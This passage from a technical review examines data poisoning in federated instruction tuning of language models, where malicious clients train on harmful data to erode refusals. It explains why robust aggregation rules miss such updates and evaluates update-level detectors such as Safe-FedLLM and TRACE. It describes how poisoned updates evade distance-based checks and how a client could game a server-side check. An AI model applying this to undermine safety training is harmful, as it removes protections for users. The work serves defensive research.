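With ten clients and one attacker, this is 0.125 if the server prepares for one attacker and 0.5 if it prepares for three. The coordinate-wise median and geometric median don't require an estimate of the number of attackers, but they still depend on a majority of clients being honest.

### Three updates per round

Ye and colleagues and Tao and colleagues tested robust rules in their ten-client federations, where the server hears from only three clients per round. The rules work only with the updates the server receives in a round, so what matters is the number of malicious clients among those three. (FoolsGold is an exception, since it also uses past updates.)

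There are 120 ways to choose three clients from ten. When three of the ten are malicious, 22 of these choices have a malicious majority. The table gives the percentage chance of a malicious majority for this and other numbers of malicious clients.

| Malicious clients in ten | None in the round | One in the round | Malicious majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 6.7 |
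| 3 | 29.2 | 52.5 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

When three in ten clients are malicious, they form the majority in almost a fifth of rounds, although Tao and colleagues describe such rounds as "rare cases". Allouah and colleagues prove guarantees for a whole training run, but these require the limit on attackers to hold in every round. With the same share of malicious clients, the chance of completing 100 rounds without a malicious majority is about one in 600 million.

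The server can't choose a good estimate of the number of attackers either. With three updates, the highest estimate that leaves an honest majority is one. This estimate is correct in 52.5 percent of rounds, too high in 29.2 percent and too low in 18.3 percent.

With three clients, Krum's original guarantee doesn't cover any attackers, because $n \ge 2f + 3$ allows only $f = 0$. Setting $f = 1$ also makes Krum's scores meaningless. Each update then has 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours, so every score is zero and the tie-break picks the lowest-numbered client. With $f = 0$, each update has one neighbour, so the two closest updates tie for the lowest score and Krum returns one of them. That update may well be malicious if two of the three clients are.

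A later version of Krum covers one attacker among three. It discards the $f$ furthest updates instead of $f + 1$, which leaves each update with one neighbour. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) describes this version and proves a constant of 12 for this case. The guarantee is loose, because if the two honest updates lie a distance $D$ apart, the result can be as far as $1.7D$ from their midpoint. The guarantee also fails whenever two of the three clients are malicious.

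With three clients, the median and a trimmed mean that removes one value from each end are identical, because both return the middle value. If two malicious clients send similar values and the honest client's value lies outside their range, the middle value comes from a malicious client.

Drawing more clients per round would fix this. In a federation of ten with three malicious clients, any seven or more include an honest majority, and nine are enough for Krum's original guarantee to cover three attackers. In larger federations, the server has to rely on probability. Allouah and colleagues trained an image classifier with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, and found that training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round. By their formula, if 30 percent of clients are malicious, the server must draw 124 per round to have a 99 percent chance of an honest majority in all of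 100 rounds. A federation with fewer than 124 clients would have to use all of them every round.

When a robust rule fails in a test with three clients per round, the failure is partly due to the test, which doesn't meet the conditions the rule requires. The result is still relevant in practice, because a real server may also receive updates from only a few clients at a time. But it is weak evidence of how the rule would perform with enough honest updates to compare.

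Li and colleagues ran a fairer test in this respect, since all their clients took part in every round and honest clients always outnumbered the others four to one. The median and geometric median still gave little protection, so client sampling can't fully explain why these rules fail.

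## Why harmful updates look statistically normal

Ye and colleagues argue that robust aggregation rules fail because a client that trains on harmful data learns mostly the same things as an honest client, so its update looks ordinary when the server compares it with the others. This explanation doesn't depend on how many clients take part in a round.

### The shared-objective argument

Ye and colleagues contrast harmful instruction data with flipped labels, which train a model directly against the correct ones. In federated instruction tuning, an honest client might train on a question about making a sandwich, with an answer that begins "Certainly!" and gives the first step. A malicious client might train on a question about making a bomb, with an answer that begins the same way. Both examples push the model towards direct, detailed answers.

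The argument has four premises:

1. Malicious and honest clients train with the same loss, on text in the same format.
2. Most of what both learn is to answer an instruction directly and in detail.
3. The part of a malicious update that removes refusal is small compared with the ordinary differences between honest clients' updates.
4. Robust aggregation rules judge an update only by comparing its numbers with those of other updates, mostly through distances and angles.

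If all four are true, the rules can't reliably pick out the malicious clients, and the part of their updates that removes refusal enters the shared model round after round.

In these experiments, Li and colleagues require malicious clients to follow the normal protocol, with the same instruction-response template and local training procedure as benign clients. The rules' definitions determine how they treat updates. The argument therefore depends on how much malicious and benign clients learn in common, and on how large the rest of a malicious update is.

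Some evidence comes from models trained on a single machine. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen chat models on maths problems in one run and on harmful examples from BeaverTails in another. They compared the main directions in which each run had changed the weights. The harmful update overlapped more with the maths update than with the update that had originally made the model safe.

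Ponkshe and colleagues also tried to remove the harmful part of an update. Training Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples raised its maths accuracy from 74 to 81 percent and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Keeping only part of the update reduced harmfulness to 1.56, but it also reduced accuracy to 75 percent, removing most of the accuracy gain.

These results show that useful and harmful training change many of the same parts of a network. The updates may still be far apart, because the overlap measure treats a direction and its opposite as identical.

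He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless training examples that do most damage to the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They first selected examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples, but this worked badly. Training on the 100 most similar examples from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 46.6 percent, compared with 53.1 percent for the 100 least similar.

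The ranking worked once they also measured similarity to safe answers to the same harmful requests. If $g$ is an example's gradient, and $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients for harmful and safe answers, the score is

$$g \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g \cdot g_{\text{safe}} = g \cdot (g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}}).$$

The 100 highest-scoring examples gave an attack success rate of 66.5 percent, and the 100 lowest-scoring gave 3.8 percent. He et al. suspect that measuring similarity only to harmful data misses some confounding factor. One plausible explanation is that a harmful answer and a safe answer to the same request share much, such as topic and language, and that subtracting one gradient from the other removes much of this overlap and leaves the difference between complying and refusing.

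Using only the first ten tokens of each answer also produced more informative gradients. These tokens often show whether the model is refusing or helping, but they make up just 5 percent of a 200-token answer. The rest mostly teaches the model to continue an answer it has already begun, which honest examples teach as well.

Ordinary chat logs contain few refusals, so most of an honest client's update has nothing to do with them. The argument that harmful updates look statistically normal would be weaker if honest clients' data contained many refusals, because their updates would then oppose the malicious ones on dangerous requests, much as correct labels oppose flipped ones.

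### A shift that distances barely show

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how an update can look normal and still do harm.

Suppose that an update has 10,000 coordinates. Every client's update contains the same common part plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate, which stands for ordinary differences between clients. Malicious clients add a shift of length 0.1 along one fixed direction. The typical squared distances are

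$$\text{two honest clients: } 2 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 2.00,$$

$$\text{an honest and a malicious client: } 2.00 + 0.1^2 = 2.01.$$

These distances vary by chance, with a standard deviation of $0.01^2 \times \sqrt{8 \times 10{,}000} \approx 0.028$. The malicious shift adds only about a third of that. If the server compared a distance that involves a malicious client with one that doesn't, the first would be larger about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

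The angles between updates are no more useful for telling malicious clients from honest ones. If the common part of the updates has a length of 1 and the noise has a typical length of 1, the cosine similarity is about 0.500 between two honest clients, 0.499 between an honest and a malicious one, and 0.502 between two malicious ones. These differences are smaller than the chance variation, which is about 0.007.

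If 30 percent of the clients are malicious and each shifts its update by 0.1 in the harmful direction, the average still shifts by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. With ten clients, the noise in the average along that direction is only about 0.003, because the clients' noise partly cancels while the malicious shifts add up. After 100 such rounds, the model has moved 3.0 in the harmful direction, 30 times the shift in any single malicious update.

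The median doesn't help if the shift is spread evenly over all 10,000 coordinates, because each coordinate then shifts by only 0.001, a tenth of the noise. With a difference this small, the median moves almost exactly as far as the average, by 0.0003 per coordinate, or 0.03 in total again. If the whole shift were in one coordinate instead, the malicious values there would lie ten standard deviations from the honest ones, and the median would block most of the shift.

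*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes earlier attacks designed to add a small, consistent bias at every step. The bias is hard to detect in any one round, but it builds up and defeats most of the older robust aggregation rules. A client that trains on harmful data every time the server selects it may produce such a bias without anyone designing it.

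The malicious updates in this calculation are hard to find only if the server doesn't know which direction is harmful. Along that direction, they lie ten standard deviations from the honest ones. Tao and colleagues report that a small classifier trained on labelled updates can tell real malicious updates from honest ones.

Comparing updates can fail completely when clients don't know their data is harmful. If every client holds the same share of harmful data, every update contains the same shift, so the distances between updates do not reflect it.

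### Looking for clusters

Ye and colleagues checked whether real updates form groups. They set up ten clients, two for each of five kinds of data. The six honest clients held instruction data from LMSYS-Chat, WildChat or Dromedary-verbose. Of the four malicious clients, two held BeaverTails data and two held model-generated harmful data.

Ye and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of updates at round 100 and plotted the results as a heatmap. The heatmap showed no distinct clusters of honest and malicious clients.

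In the paper's plot of client weights, the robust aggregation rules FoolsGold, Krum, DnC and residual reweighting all gave malicious clients some weight, and Krum gave two honest clients none.

This is direct evidence that harmful updates can look ordinary, but it comes from a single, unusual round. The learning rate falls during training and is near its lowest at round 100, when clients have little left to learn and chance may account for more of each update. Early updates might look different. The test was also difficult for Krum, whose original guarantee requires at least eleven updates to tolerate four attackers.

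### Small gains on chat data

If harmful updates look ordinary, robust aggregation rules should improve safety very little. The table shows the MD-Judge scores Ye and colleagues measured when three in ten clients were malicious. Each column heading lists the honest data first, then the harmful data.

| Rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, generated |
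|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 66.15 | 66.15 | 43.27 | 43.27 |
| FedAvg | 25.96 | 11.35 | 12.31 | 5.78 |
| Median | 23.85 | 13.65 | 10.58 | 10.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35 | 9.62 | 14.04 | 5.96 |
| Krum | 27.88 | 16.73 | 9.42 | 7.89 |
| DnC | 25.38 | 12.12 | 7.12 | 9.04 |
| FoolsGold | 25.00 | 12.12 | 10.96 | 6.35 |
| Residual reweighting | 23.65 | 10.19 | 10.77 | 6.15 |

Of the 24 scores for robust rules, 13 are higher than FedAvg's under the same attack and 11 are lower. The largest gain is Krum's 5.4 points, in a federation whose score had fallen by 55. Many of the differences may be noise, because when Ye and colleagues ran the same six rules on WildChat with no attackers, the scores still ranged from 40.00 to 46.15, compared with 43.27 for FedAvg.

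Larger federations gave similar results. With 30 malicious clients among 100, DnC raised the MD-Judge score from 9.42 to only 15.19, while the score without an attack was 54.62.

Ye and colleagues write in their abstract that existing defences bring "at most 4% absolute improvement". This figure roughly matches the MD-Judge scores but omits much larger gains on the Rule score, which counts refusal phrases. With WildChat and generated data, the defence DnC raised the Rule score from 30.58 to 45.58. With WildChat and BeaverTails, and two malicious clients in ten, DnC raised it from 36.15 to 56.73, reversing almost half of the drop caused by the attack.

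There are reasons to discount these gains. In the run with generated data, 78 more of the 520 answers contained a refusal phrase under DnC, but MD-Judge rated only 17 more as safe. The gain with two malicious clients has no MD-Judge score to check it against, and it fits badly with the neighbouring results:

| Malicious clients in ten | FedAvg | Krum | DnC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.81 | 47.69 | 47.88 |
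| 2 | 36.15 | 53.08 | 56.73 |
| 3 | 38.65 | 40.00 | 41.15 |
| 4 | 34.04 | 36.92 | 34.23 |

With one malicious client, both rules did worse than plain averaging. Both also scored higher with two malicious clients than with one, which is hard to explain except by chance. The rules may help somewhat when 20 percent of clients are malicious, but one run per setting isn't enough to show that.

Tao and colleagues repeated the test on Llama3.1-8B with seven rules and three in ten clients malicious. Two of the rules were newer: FLAME, which filters out suspicious updates, and LASA, which works layer by layer. With WildChat and BeaverTails, all seven rules scored below FedAvg's 7.88 on MD-Judge. The best result in any of the four federations was Multi-Krum's rise from 14.81 to 20.58, compared with 75.77 without an attack. The Rule scores again moved more, in both directions. LASA raised the score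 by 10 points in one federation, and FLAME lowered it by 12 in another.

FLAME did better in a later test. In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks in sequence, each covering a different area of safety, again with three malicious clients in ten. After the first task, the MD-Judge score was 41.26 with FedAvg, 48.95 with LASA and 59.21 with FLAME. FLAME's lead over FedAvg shrank from 18 points at that stage to an average of 6 across all four tasks after the last one.

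All these experiments drew only three clients per round, so they can't show how much of the failure is due to the updates themselves.

### When every client takes part

Li and colleagues avoided that problem because all fifteen of their clients, including three malicious ones, took part in every round. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench, in percent, for Phi-3.5-Mini after 20 rounds. Lower is better, and the original model scored 1.3.

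| Rule | All honest clients hold medical questions | All hold maths problems | Half hold each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

The median and the geometric median gave little protection with any of the data. DnC and ClippedClustering blocked the attack almost completely when every honest client held medical questions, and attack success on JailbreakBench also stayed below 2 percent. Both rules failed when half the honest clients held maths problems instead.

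The medical result contradicts the strongest version of the shared-objective argument, that harmful updates always look normal, because a rule that compares updates detected the harmful ones. They may have stood out because the honest clients trained on multiple-choice medical exam questions and learned to pick an option, while the malicious clients learned to write out harmful advice. Honest clients that train on chat logs also learn to write out answers, so harmful updates may stand out less among theirs.

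The invented calculation can also show why two rules succeeded where the medians failed. Suppose the malicious shift is 1.0 instead of 0.1, and three of fifteen clients are malicious. The squared distance is then 3.00 between an honest and a malicious client, and 2.00 between two honest ones. That difference is more than 20 times the chance variation, so a rule that compares whole updates can easily find the malicious clients and exclude them.

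In any single coordinate, however, the shift is only 0.01, the same size as the noise. The malicious values therefore overlap with the honest ones, and the coordinate-wise median moves about 0.18 in the harmful direction, nearly as far as the plain average, which moves 0.20. The geometric median moves about 0.16, because it gives distant updates less weight but never removes them.

### Honest differences as cover

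Now suppose that six honest clients hold medical questions and six hold maths problems, and that their updates lie at −1 and +1 respectively along a separate direction. The malicious clients, whose data belongs to neither subject, lie at 0. The main direction of variation now runs between the two subjects. DnC scores clients by their distance from the middle along that direction, so it would give the honest clients the highest scores and remove some of them, but keep the malicious ones.

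ClippedClustering would fail differently. It forms two clusters, and in this example each subject's updates resemble the malicious ones more than they resemble the other subject's. The malicious clients would therefore be grouped with one subject's clients, making a cluster of nine and leaving six in the other. The rule would keep the larger cluster and discard the smaller, which would raise the malicious share from 20 to 33 percent.

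The accuracy scores from the mixed federation are partly consistent with this. Under DnC, accuracy on medical questions fell from the original model's 56.9 percent to 52.0, while accuracy on maths rose from 80.0 to 83.2. DnC may have removed medical clients more often than maths clients. Under ClippedClustering, accuracy rose on both subjects, so that rule can't have discarded the same subject in every round. Li and colleagues don't report which clients the rules removed.

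Differences between honest clients can't explain every failure. When all the honest clients held maths problems, their data was as uniform as in the medical federation, yet attack success reached 85.5 percent with DnC, far higher than with plain averaging. DnC may have removed honest clients and so given the malicious ones more weight. Medical accuracy fell to 26.2 percent with plain averaging but only to 42.4 percent with DnC, which weakly suggests that the model learned less from the maths clients under DnC. ClippedClustering held attack success to 3.0 percent on the same data.

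Karimireddy and colleagues show that such differences can make robust aggregation rules fail even when nobody attacks. In their simplest example, about half the clients send +1 and the rest send −1. The true average is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1 or −1.

Robust aggregation rules can ignore honest clients whose data is unusual. In one experiment, 20 honest clients trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others. When the clients' data differed, accuracy was 98.8 percent with plain averaging, 89.9 with Krum, 82.6 with the geometric median and 80.4 with the median. The networks trained with the three robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. A robust rule might similarly ignore the few clients whose data contains refusals.

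An attacker can exploit this without sending anything unusual. In another of their experiments, five of 25 clients copied the update of one honest client. Accuracy fell to 37.3 percent with Krum and 64.3 percent with the median, but stayed at 92.7 percent with plain averaging. No rule could have filtered out the copies by their content, because they were identical to an honest update.

Theoretical work suggests that better rules can't fully solve the problem. *Fixing by Mixing* notes that a server can mistake an honest client with unusual data for an attacker. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves a lower limit on the error caused by this kind of ambiguity. The proof constructs two learning problems that have different correct solutions but for which a robust rule can return the same result. The server then trains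 the same model for both problems, so the model must be wrong for at least one of them.

Plain averaging can even work better than robust aggregation. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who train on false labels but otherwise follow the protocol, much like the malicious clients here. Peng and colleagues proved that when honest clients' data differs enough, the plain average has a smaller worst-case error than leading robust rules. In the mixed federation of Li and colleagues, plain averaging likewise had lower attack success than three of the four robust rules, but by no more than five points, and attack success was still 77.5 percent. The proof also concerns error on the whole learning task, and a model can do well by that measure but still stop refusing harmful requests.

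Harmful updates might be easier to detect if the server compared only clients with similar data, for example by applying ClippedClustering separately to medical and maths clients. The results on single subjects suggest that this could work, but none of these studies tried it. The server would have to know each client's subject without seeing its data, and malicious clients could all claim the same subject. In Li and colleagues' federation, three attackers would then be grouped with six honest clients instead of twelve.

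## Whether a trained detector can find harmful updates

Ye and colleagues compared honest and malicious updates, found no clusters, and call the two indistinguishable. Tao and colleagues, using the same datasets and federation design, report that a simple classifier separates the two almost perfectly. Both results can be true, because the classifier is trained on labeled updates, which the robust aggregation rules don't have.

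A robust rule compares a few unlabelled updates by distances and angles, which add up differences across all the parameters. A probe is a small classifier trained in advance on labelled updates, so it has learned which direction of change is associated with harmful data. In the previous section's hypothetical calculation, malicious updates stood out by ten standard deviations along that direction, although their distances looked normal.

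The same invented numbers give a rough idea of how many labelled updates a probe needs. The simplest estimate of the harmful direction is the average malicious update minus the average honest one. With ten labelled updates of each kind, chance differences dominate the estimate, and malicious updates lie only 2.2 standard deviations from honest ones along the estimated direction. The gap grows to 5.8 standard deviations with 100 of each kind and 8.5 with 500.

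Tao and colleagues also show plots in which honest and malicious updates form separate groups. They made these partly with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the projection that best separates the groups. When there are more dimensions than points, a projection can separate the groups even if the labels are random, so the plots are weak evidence, and the tests on new updates are better.

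### How Safe-FedLLM works

The defence proposed by Tao and colleagues, Safe-FedLLM, has five steps:

1. Before the real federation starts, the developers simulate one in which half the clients are malicious, and record labelled updates from its first ten rounds.
2. From each update they take the changes to the LoRA $B$ matrices in the model's first layer and join them into one long vector $x$.
3. They divide $x$ by its length, which leaves only its direction.
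4. They train a logistic regression to turn the result into a probability that the client is malicious.
5. In the real federation, the server uses the finished probe to reduce the weight of suspicious clients.

The probability is

$$s = \sigma\left(a^\top \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} + c\right),$$

where training sets the weights $a$ and the constant $c$. For Llama3.1-8B, Tao and colleagues count 3.41 million trainable parameters, which matches rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. If that is the layout, $x$ holds 40,960 numbers, about 1.2 percent of a full update.

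The server gives each client $i$ a security factor $w_i$ between 0 and 1. FedAvg's usual weights then become

$$\frac{n_i w_i}{\sum_j n_j w_j},$$

where $n_i$ is the client's number of examples. Tao and colleagues tested three ways of setting the factor.

The step version applies the probe after each of a client's ten local training steps and flags any step that scores 0.8 or more. The client's factor is the share of its steps that were not flagged, with older rounds counting slightly less. Ignoring the starting values, a client with nine flagged steps in its first round and ten in its second would have a factor of about 0.05.

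The client version scores only the final update and averages the resulting factors over all the rounds the client has taken part in. It never fully excludes a client, because even a score of 1 leaves a factor of 0.13. If the other two clients in the round score 0, a client with that factor supplies 6 percent of the round's average instead of 33 percent.

In the shadow version, each client also trains a second adapter only for the probe to score. This adapter never enters the shared model. If the probe flags a share $\rho$ of the adapter's steps, the factor is $(1-\rho)^7$. The factor falls to 0.48 if the probe flags one step in ten, and to 0.08 if it flags three in ten.

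The shadow adapter is a response to drift. As the shared model changes and the learning rate falls, clients' updates increasingly differ from the ones the probe learned from, so the server stops revising the step and client factors after round 20. The shadow adapter's factors stay reliable because it doesn't depend on the shared model, and the server can keep revising them.

If the average factor in a round is below 0.2, the server skips the round and keeps the old model. When two of the three clients are malicious, an accurate probe gives nearly all the weight to the honest one. A robust rule would favor the two malicious clients because it assumes that most updates are honest, an assumption the probe doesn't rely on.

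### Results in the simulated federations

The table shows MD-Judge scores for Llama3.1-8B with three malicious clients out of ten. The column headings list the honest data first, then the harmful data.

| Method | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no malicious clients | 75.77 | 75.77 | 53.85 | 52.69 |
| FedAvg | 14.81 | 12.31 | 7.88 | 5.77 |
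| Multi-Krum | 20.58 | 15.38 | 4.42 | 5.01 |
| Step version | 76.35 | 74.42 | 52.50 | 52.50 |
| Client version | 65.96 | 78.08 | 54.81 | 55.77 |
| Shadow version | 77.12 | 79.04 | 51.35 | 51.35 |

The probe restored nearly all the lost safety, while Multi-Krum restored almost none. In the first column, the shadow version scored slightly higher than the federation without malicious clients, but the difference of seven answers out of 520 is probably noise.

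Helpfulness changed little in most runs. The clearest exception was the step version with WildChat and BeaverTails, which scored 3.02 on MT-Bench, compared with 3.95 for undefended FedAvg.

The shadow version still scored 75.38 in the first federation when half the clients were malicious. With WildChat and generated data, it scored only 36.73 with the same share of malicious clients, although it detected every malicious update and raised no false alarms. Even with perfect detection, the model learns from the data of five honest clients instead of ten, and earlier results suggest that Llama3.1-8B depends heavily on that data for its refusals.

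The results for Qwen2.5-7B are more mixed:

| Method | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no malicious clients | 96.15 | 96.73 | 95.00 | 95.77 |
| FedAvg | 44.23 | 31.35 | 37.69 | 26.35 |
| Multi-Krum | 59.04 | 60.58 | 60.96 | 56.15 |
| DnC | 67.12 | 63.27 | 64.62 | 60.58 |
| FLAME | 61.15 | 69.23 | 62.31 | 62.31 |
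| Step version | 58.46 | 92.12 | 72.12 | 95.38 |
| Client version | 56.73 | 73.27 | 75.77 | 95.77 |
| Shadow version | 96.92 | 96.35 | 95.96 | 96.35 |

Robust rules helped this model much more than they helped Llama3.1-8B. This fits the model's more gradual loss of refusal as the malicious share rises. In the first column, Multi-Krum, DnC, FLAME and FoolsGold (60.96) did better than the step and client versions. Only the shadow version worked well in all eight federations.

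Tao and colleagues found that on Llama3.1-8B, the client version of the probe caught every malicious update in the first federation and wrongly flagged 7.5 percent of the honest ones. Across all the datasets and malicious shares they tried with this model, the client version's false alarm rate ranged from 2.5 to 17.2 percent, while the shadow version's never exceeded 0.6 percent.

These rates seem to come from only 60 updates per federation, the number that three clients per round would send in 20 rounds. The 7.5 percent rate, for example, is consistent with three false alarms among 40 honest updates. If the sample is that small, the rates would describe the early rounds, when the probe works best. A separate plot shows that the precision of the step and client versions falls in later rounds.

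The defence added five minutes to training, which took two hours and 35 minutes with FedAvg. However, its shadow version doubled graphics memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes, more than a consumer graphics card usually has.

### What the tests leave open

Tao and colleagues trained and tested the probe on separate examples, but drew both sets from the same four collections. In both sets, every honest client held LMSYS-Chat or WildChat logs, and every malicious client held BeaverTails or generated data. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise the style of the collections instead of compliance with harmful requests. Testing it on an unfamiliar harmful dataset would help to show which it learned, and so would testing it on clients whose data pairs harmful requests with refusals.

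Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the probe also needs the same random LoRA initialisation in training and in use. LoRA multiplies two matrices, $B$ and $A$, so if $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$. The same data therefore changes $B$ differently when $A$ starts from different random values. A server could meet this condition fairly easily by sending every client the $A$ it used to train the probe. But federated training then changes $A$ as well, which may be one cause of the drift.

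A probe trained for one model may also work poorly on another, even with the same data. An operator who changes the base model would have to simulate a new federation and train a new probe.

Freezing the factors after round 20 suits a small federation, where nearly every client has taken part by then. If the server drew three clients per round from 100, about 54 percent of the clients would not have taken part by round 20. The server would have no score for them, or for any client that joined later.

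The shadow version has a more basic weakness, because the suspected client trains the shadow adapter and the server can't confirm that it used the same data for both adapters. The malicious clients in the simulation ran the check honestly, which a real attacker has no reason to do. The step version also depends on the client, because under ordinary FedAvg a client sends only its final update, not the nine before it. Only the client version works with what the server already receives, and it was the weakest of the three on Qwen2.5-7B in two of the four federations.

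*Ghost in the Cloud*, a 2026 conference paper, found that a malicious participant can evade server-side checks.

### Detectors tested outside federations

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a kind of control that the Safe-FedLLM tests lack. They fine-tuned pairs of models on the same harmful requests and ordinary examples, in the same order and with the same random seed. One model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other learned to refuse them. A detector that responds only to dangerous topics would give both models the same score.

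Their detector, TRACE, uses labels more simply than a trained classifier does. The operator fine-tunes several reference models, each on only harmful, only refusal or only ordinary data. Let $\mu_C$ be the average update from harmful training, and $\mu_N$ the midpoint between the average updates from refusal and ordinary training. TRACE then finds the combination of $\mu_C$ and $\mu_N$, with no negative weights, that is closest to the new update. The score is essentially $\mu_C$'s share of the total weight. For example, if the closest combination is $0.6\mu_C + 0.2\mu_N$, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Four to eight reference models of each kind were enough.

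Bao and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful update scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the matched pairs, TRACE averaged 0.988 across four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the reference and test models were trained on different harmful datasets, it reached 1.000. An update therefore carries evidence of compliance itself, not just of a familiar dataset. This makes it more plausible that Safe-FedLLM's probe detects a real signal.

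These models still differ greatly from those in a federation. TRACE measures changes from one fixed starting model, but a federation's starting model changes every round. Most of the test models had trained for 100 steps at four times the learning rate that Tao and colleagues used, so their updates were much larger than a client's ten-step update. Bao and colleagues found that purely harmful training already scored higher after ten steps, but they don't report runs that short in which only a small share of the data was harmful.

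Training on labeled examples doesn't guarantee a useful detector. Bao and colleagues also tried PEFTGuard, a supervised classifier designed to find backdoors, and its AUROC on the matched pairs was 0.15. It usually ranked the model that had learned to refuse as the more harmful one. A server that relied on it would reduce the influence of the clients that teach refusal. TRACE scored only 0.23 on models with hidden triggers, and 0.72 after the researchers added reference models with such triggers.

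*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) shows that a detector can fail on adapters made by a method it wasn't trained on. A logistic regression on the weights of LoRA adapters perfectly separated healthy adapters from those trained with reversed preferences. But it ranked every adapter made by writing a change directly into the weights as healthier than every adapter trained with reversed preferences. The experiment covered only 38 adapters for one 3-billion-parameter model, and the directly written adapters produced broken text, which made them unfit to deploy. Still, Paul concludes that a detector needs separate calibration for each training method.

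Some detectors run the model instead of inspecting its weights. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) gives the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts and compares their internal states, without any labelled harmful examples. On a model of 0.5 billion parameters, this perfectly separated clean fine-tuning from fine-tuning in which 1 percent of the data was harmful medical advice. When Bao and colleagues ran CANARY in their own four settings, its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.73. A perfect score in a detector's first tests may therefore not predict how well it performs elsewhere, and Safe-FedLLM has not yet been tested further.

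Not all federated detectors have been tested on refusal. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a graph network to find bad LoRA updates from their relations to each other and to past checkpoints. The paper tests the network on sorting news stories and questions by topic, so the results can't show whether it would protect refusal.

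### Clients with mixed or safety-neutral data

Safe-FedLLM's malicious clients held only harmful data. An unwitting client holds mostly good data, so its update should lie between an honest and a malicious one. TRACE scores rise steadily with the harmful share, and they distinguished updates trained on 5 percent harmful data from harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.995. A detector could therefore identify a client whose logs contain a few harmful answers.

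It is less clear what the server should do about such a client. Most of the client's data is good, and reducing its weight would lose some of the benefit of that data, as excluding it would. The scores also rise steadily, so there is no natural cut-off.

Weighting fails if every client holds the same share of harmful data, as in Noh and Baek's federation. The clients would all get roughly the same security factor, which cancels out of the formula and leaves plain FedAvg. If that shared factor were below 0.2, the server would skip every round and the model would never be trained.

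Training on safety-neutral data can also weaken refusal, but developers would naturally label the resulting updates as benign, so the probe would learn to classify them as benign too. TRACE also assumes that ordinary training is harmless, since it uses such training for half of its harmless reference point.

A probe trained on openly harmful data might still react to some harmless-looking data that lowers refusal, but the updates from the two kinds of data appear only weakly similar. Wang and colleagues compared updates to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 25 training steps. The update from one harmful dataset had a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the update from another harmful dataset, 0.14 with an update from harmless-looking data that lowers refusal, and 0.11 with one from ordinary data.

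It may be easier to look for this kind of damage in individual examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a method that searches instruction data for examples whose gradients point towards unsafe behaviour, even if their text looks harmless. Training on the filtered data reduced the success of an automated jailbreak by up to 22 percent, a better result than filtering with a language model as judge. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic problems told as stories. The method requires access to the examples, so in a federation it would have to run on the clients' devices.

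### When the server receives only the sum

Safe-FedLLM needs each client's update separately, but under secure aggregation the server gets only their sum.

One common approach hides each update behind random numbers that cancel in the total. Suppose three clients have updates of 0.10, −0.10 and 0.40 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one member adds and the other subtracts. If clients 1 and 2 share the number 5, clients 1 and 3 share 2, and clients 2 and 3 share 8, the clients send

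$$0.10 + 5 + 2 = 7.10, \qquad -0.10 - 5 + 8 = 2.90, \qquad 0.40 - 2 - 8 = -9.60.$$

The server adds these to get 0.40, the correct total, but learns nothing useful from the separate numbers. Real protocols use much larger random numbers and have to handle clients that drop out. *CQSA* (2026) points out that hiding the updates also makes it harder for the server to detect bad ones.

The table shows which defences remain possible.

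| Defence | What it needs | Works with secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|
| Median, Krum, DnC, FoolsGold and similar rules | Each client's update | No |
| Safe-FedLLM, client version | Each client's final update | No |
| Safe-FedLLM, step version | Each client's update after every local step | No |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow version | Each client's shadow updates, and control over its weight | No |
| Running each client's model on test prompts | Each client's model | No |
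| On-device filtering | The examples, on the client's own device | Yes |
| Testing or retraining the shared model | The averaged model | Yes |

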